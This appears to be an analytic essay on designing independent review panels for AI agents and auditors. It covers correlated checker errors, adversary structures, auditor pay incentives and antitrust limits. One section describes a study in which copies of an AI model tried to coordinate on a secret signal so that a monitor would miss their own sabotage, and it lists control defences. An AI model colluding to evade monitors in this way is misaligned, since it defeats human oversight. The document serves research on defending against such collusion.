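*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a voting rule that accounts for correlation between checkers. A group of AI models checks every change another AI agent proposes to a company's cloud computers, such as opening a firewall or deleting old backups. The system selects checkers so that no two have an estimated error correlation above a limit, which is lower for riskier changes. Checkers with better records get more weight, and some specialists have a veto.

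| Who checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A group of checkers with the same model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A mixed group under the full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |

A group that used only one model was no better at stopping unsafe changes than an agent that checked its own work. In the mixed group, dropping the diversity requirements raised unsafe approvals from 0.3% to 6.9%. He and Yu also simulated checkers whose errors were fully correlated, and the rate rose to 8.4%.

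These results come from invented scenarios, and 0.3% is only about two of 600 trials. The correlation estimates are a bigger weakness, because He and Yu based them on 100 practice scenarios in three fields, about 33 per field. A checker that errs 10% of the time makes three or four mistakes in 33 scenarios, which is too few to estimate a correlation reliably. A limit on pairs would also accept panel 1 above, in which all three auditors miss the same quarter of faults.

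### Listing who might fail together

Cryptographers have a method that needs no correlation estimates. In 1997 Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer replaced the corruption threshold with a list of the coalitions that might be corrupted, called a general adversary structure. They showed that the parties can compute any function securely against semi-honest coalitions if no two coalitions on the list together include every party, and against malicious coalitions if no three do. If the parties have a broadcast channel and accept a tiny chance of error, the two-coalition condition is enough for malicious coalitions too.

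The usual limits of one half and one third are special cases. If the list contains every group of t parties, two groups can cover all n parties when t ≥ n/2, and three can when t ≥ n/3.

Consider a panel of six auditors with three sources of funding and two AI models:

| Auditor | Paid by | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A | The developer | X |
| B | The developer | Y |
| C | The government | X |
| D | The government | Y |
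| E | An insurer | X |
| F | An insurer | Y |

No payer controls more than two of the six, so the panel passes a head count by payer. If auditors with the same model may also fail together, the list becomes AB, CD, EF, ACE and BDF. The last two together cover everyone, so the panel fails. If A, C and E approve a system while B, D and F reject it, nobody can tell which model is wrong. Hiring more auditors who use X or Y wouldn't help, because the users of the two models would still cover the whole panel.

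If E switches to a third model, Z, the coalitions are AB, CD, EF, AC and BDF, plus E alone. No two of them cover everyone, so the panel passes this test without a seventh auditor. Counting approvals is still unreliable, because B, D and F could force a wrongful pass if three approvals were enough and a wrongful block if four were required.

A rule that uses the list avoids both errors. The panel approves a system only if all the auditors who reject it belong to a single coalition on the list. If B, D and F reject a safe system, it passes, because a fault in model Y could explain all three rejections. If they approve an unsafe system, A, C and E reject it, and the system fails because no listed coalition contains all three.

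The rule assumes that honest auditors are right and that only one listed coalition fails at a time. If the government could corrupt C and D while a fault in model Z affected E, the list would need to include CDE. A corrupt developer and a fault in model Y could together affect A, B, D and F, which would add ABDF. CDE and ABDF together include every auditor, so the panel would fail again. The stricter three-coalition condition would require at least four payers and four models, but auditors who publish signed verdicts don't need it.

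A list of what auditors share will omit any dependency its compiler doesn't know about. Bybit's three signers, for example, would have looked independent to anyone who overlooked the website they shared. Ghanem and Al-Bander sensibly suggest treating auditors as dependent unless they disclose which models and tools they use.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence about auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the firms that measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and sent engineers to recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors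 more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings clustered just below the legal limit, a pattern that can reveal false reports even without a recheck. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment introduced the reforms together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

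These results cast doubt on the idea that the choice of model matters more than who pays the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an outside auditor paid by the audited company reports 90% of what it finds. In Gujarat, such auditors reported violations only about an eighth as often as they occurred. If AI auditors were equally reluctant to report, even a firm with unrelated models and tamper-evident records would report only about 10% of missed faults, not the 77% that Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate.

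Random rechecks can expose false reports without anyone having to prove collusion. If an auditor falsifies a fifth of its reports, ten random rechecks have an 89% chance of including at least one false report. Recheckers must be outside the coalition, and the auditor must not know in advance which reports they will examine.

### Collusion among AI agents

Past correlation is a poor guide to deliberate collusion, because colluders can behave independently during tests and coordinate only when it matters. Copies of an AI model may be able to collude without communicating. In *Subversion via Focal Points* (2025), Olli Järviniemi had two isolated copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet write instructions for a programmer and a monitor. The instructions were supposed to make the monitor catch every sabotaged program in a test set but let the programmer's own sabotage through. The copies usually failed to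 choose the same secret signal, but sometimes succeeded. Newer models may be better at coordinating this way.

Ghanem and Al-Bander describe several defences from research on AI control, which studies how to use models safely even if they try to cause harm. Paraphrasing messages between agents can destroy hidden signals in the wording. Having an agent answer several times makes an unusual answer stand out. A weaker but more trusted model can also do the monitoring. Planting known faults catches a monitor that approves everything, but it wouldn't expose a monitor like Järviniemi's, which was meant to catch every planted fault. Ghanem's *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) searches for hidden coordination without access to the agents' internal workings.

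### Safety cooperation and antitrust law

When laboratories check one another, they also have to avoid collusion in the legal sense. US antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors couldn't justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

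Cooperation on safety can also conceal an agreement to do less. In 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to introduce the controls sooner. The carmakers settled.

By analogy, two laboratories face fairly little legal risk if they publish test results and then decide separately what to release. The risk is higher if they jointly promise to delay their products, or if competitors vote on whether one of them may release a system. A regulator could run the vote instead, with the laboratories supplying only evidence.

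This would also make the panel more independent. Rival laboratories all benefit if a competitor can't release its system, so a list of possible coalitions should group them together. They might also agree to approve one another's systems.
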